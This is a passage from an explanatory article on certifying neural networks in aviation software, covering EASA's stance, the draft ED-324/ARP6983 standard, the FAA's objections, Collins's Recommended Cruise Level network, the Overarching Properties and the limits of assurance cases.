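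For now, EASA does not intend to accept machine learning in components at Level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will not reduce a network's assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. This could be a problem for the two-network sign reader, because its developers argued that each network needed only Level D in a Level C system.

### The draft industry standard

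The joint committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is now drafting a standard for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It is meant to work alongside DO-178C, which would stay unchanged.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the scope of the standard of the same name. The standard's first issue covers only models that learn offline, before installation, from examples with known answers. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment requires Level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors.

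The draft treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". The code that converts smoke readings from percentages to fractions would belong to this unit, so tests of the unit would cover it.

De Cacqueray and colleagues list three implementation processes: designing the hardware and software architecture, building and verifying each item in it, and integrating the items and verifying the whole. An item is a single piece of software or hardware that developers can verify under the existing standards. Before developers apply those standards to the design, they must make sure that the trained model will keep its performance on the real architecture.

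According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, nobody can verify this fidelity item by item, so developers have to assess it after integration. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose engineers split a network between two processors, and each half may add an error of up to 0.001. If the second half can also magnify errors in its input tenfold, the complete network's error may reach:

10 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.011

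Each half passes its own test, but the network would exceed a limit of 0.008.

The standard, ED-324, is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and the working group next meets on 7 December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. EASA had worried that the standard might come too late to support its rulemaking, and it has already had to publish and consult on its first proposal without a finished standard.

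### The FAA's objection

The FAA has a different concern. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, and wants more emphasis on evaluating the deployed model itself. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics:

| Characteristic | What the developer should establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected ones in the data |
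| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain |
| Expected error | How large the errors are likely to be in use |
| Level of confidence | How good the model's calculated output is, as a statistical measure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs |

Developers would set requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA has a good argument about implementation faults. A team can follow every step of a process and still use a compiler with an unknown bug, but measurements on the deployed program include the bug's effects.

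In its presentation, the committee defends the draft's approach but does not directly answer the objection. It calls the approach "performance-based" and says that objectives control the development, that their rigour depends on the effect on safety, and that engineers set performance and data requirements at system level. On deployment, it says that a model is software and is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. For a network that is expected to be wrong on 1% of images, "correct" can only mean that its errors stay within agreed limits. Someone has to measure those errors on the deployed system, as the FAA wants.

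The disagreement therefore seems mostly about emphasis. The draft standard includes verification after integration, and the FAA's list includes data completeness, which nobody can establish just by running the finished program. If the test images contain no snow, the deployed model's score will not show the gap, but a record of how the team collected them might.

The FAA also defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than most engineers do, as the model's output for inputs outside its operational design domain. If the smoke network's domain is readings from 0 to 1, its false alarm at −2 and −0.5 is unintended behaviour. If a conversion fault makes it miss real smoke at 0.2 and 0.7, that would count as poor precision or a large error instead. This definition makes the term easier to apply, but it leaves unwanted behaviour inside the domain to be caught by error statistics, which can hide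 failures in rare conditions.

### The Recommended Cruise Level function

The FAA has agreed on evidence for one small neural network, used in Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function. The function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose a Level D function so that they could work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

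Collins began with a paper describing the network and its evidence:

| What the weights cannot explain | What Collins supplied |
|---|---|
| What the network is for, and where it should work | Its architecture, intended use and operational design domain |
| How the network came to behave as it does | The data, how the team collected and selected them, and the training tools and settings |
| Whether it does its job | Test results for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function's other criteria |

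The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which is how the company shows that it meets the rules. They recorded it in an approved "issue paper", which the FAA usually uses to settle new technical questions for a project. The agreement applies to several FAA standards for aircraft equipment. The network was only part of a larger program, but that did not reduce the rigour required for it.

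This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom, Cofer, works at Collins. They conclude that developers can certify machine learning under existing processes if they supply enough data and analysis. The case supports this conclusion for simple advisory functions. It provides little evidence about replacing traces at higher levels, because Collins did not have to account for individual weights at Level D.

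Engineers could also check the network's answers against those of the original algorithm, on as many inputs as they liked. Most image networks can't be checked this way, because no such algorithm exists for tasks like recognising a runway in fog.

The test results in Collins's paper were for the trained model. DO-178C still requires tests of the object code at Level D. Those tests should reveal an implementation fault that makes the advice clearly worse, but they might miss one that affects only a few unusual flights.

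### Arguing that extra behaviour is harmless

Collins and the FAA agreed on evidence for one function. The Overarching Properties are a more general alternative to fixed lists of objectives, which regulators, researchers and industry engineers developed with the FAA's support. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), Holloway explains the three properties that a developer must demonstrate. They can be applied to the gear warning:

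| Property | What the developer must show | In the gear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want | Crews need a warning below 1,000 feet if the gear is not locked |
| Correctness | The implementation does what the definition calls for, under foreseeable conditions | The program gives the warning whenever it should |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact | The forgotten workshop switch cannot cause unacceptable harm |

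Under the traditional method, the team would delete the switch or write a requirement for it. With innocuity, the team can leave it in and show, for example, that a separate circuit disables it after takeoff.

The properties do not prescribe any particular evidence, such as a traceability matrix or a coverage measurement. Developers can instead present an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence and explains why the evidence supports it. Part of a case for the smoke network might read:

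- Claim: impossible detector readings cannot cause a harmful false alarm.
  - The program rejects readings below 0 or above 1 before they reach the network. Evidence: code review and tests.
  - When it rejects a reading, it tells the crew that the detector has failed. Evidence: tests of the complete system.
  - Crews can respond safely to a failed detector. Evidence: the aircraft's safety assessment.

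This argument works without explaining the weights, because it relies on a few lines of ordinary code that reviewers can check.

Innocuity is harder to apply to a network, because its definition refers to *parts* of the implementation. The node that causes the smoke network's false alarm is also needed to detect real smoke, so it is not an extra part. A developer who read the definition literally could find nothing to examine and conclude that the network was innocuous. The false alarm would then have to be caught under intent, because nobody had defined what the network should do with negative readings.

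A developer could argue about unrequested *behaviour* instead of unrequested parts, but the argument would also have to cover behaviour nobody has discovered. That requires a safeguard outside the network. For the cruise function, the safeguard is the pilot, who can reject a bad suggestion. For a more automated system, it could be a run-time monitor. The strength of the argument then depends on how reliably the pilot or monitor detects a dangerous output.

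### Can a persuasive argument be wrong?

An assurance case failed to prevent at least one major accident. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case that was supposed to identify such hazards. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of service, and had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

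Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a form of confirmation bias. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe. The risk of bias may be greater for a neural network, because a developer can easily collect thousands of correct answers without testing the condition that matters.

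It is also difficult to judge when an argument is strong enough. Some researchers have proposed calculating a numerical confidence in the conclusion from the confidence in each piece of evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) showed that such techniques can give implausible results and found little evidence that they work in practice, so regulators still have to rely on expert judgement.

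Traditional standards have the same problem, because they also rest on an argument, much of it unwritten, as Holloway and Graydon found with DO-178C. An explicit assurance case at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to assurance cases, developers record possible objections, called defeaters, and try to answer them. One defeater for almost any network is that it may behave dangerously in a condition nobody has listed, and good test results in the listed conditions do not rule this out.
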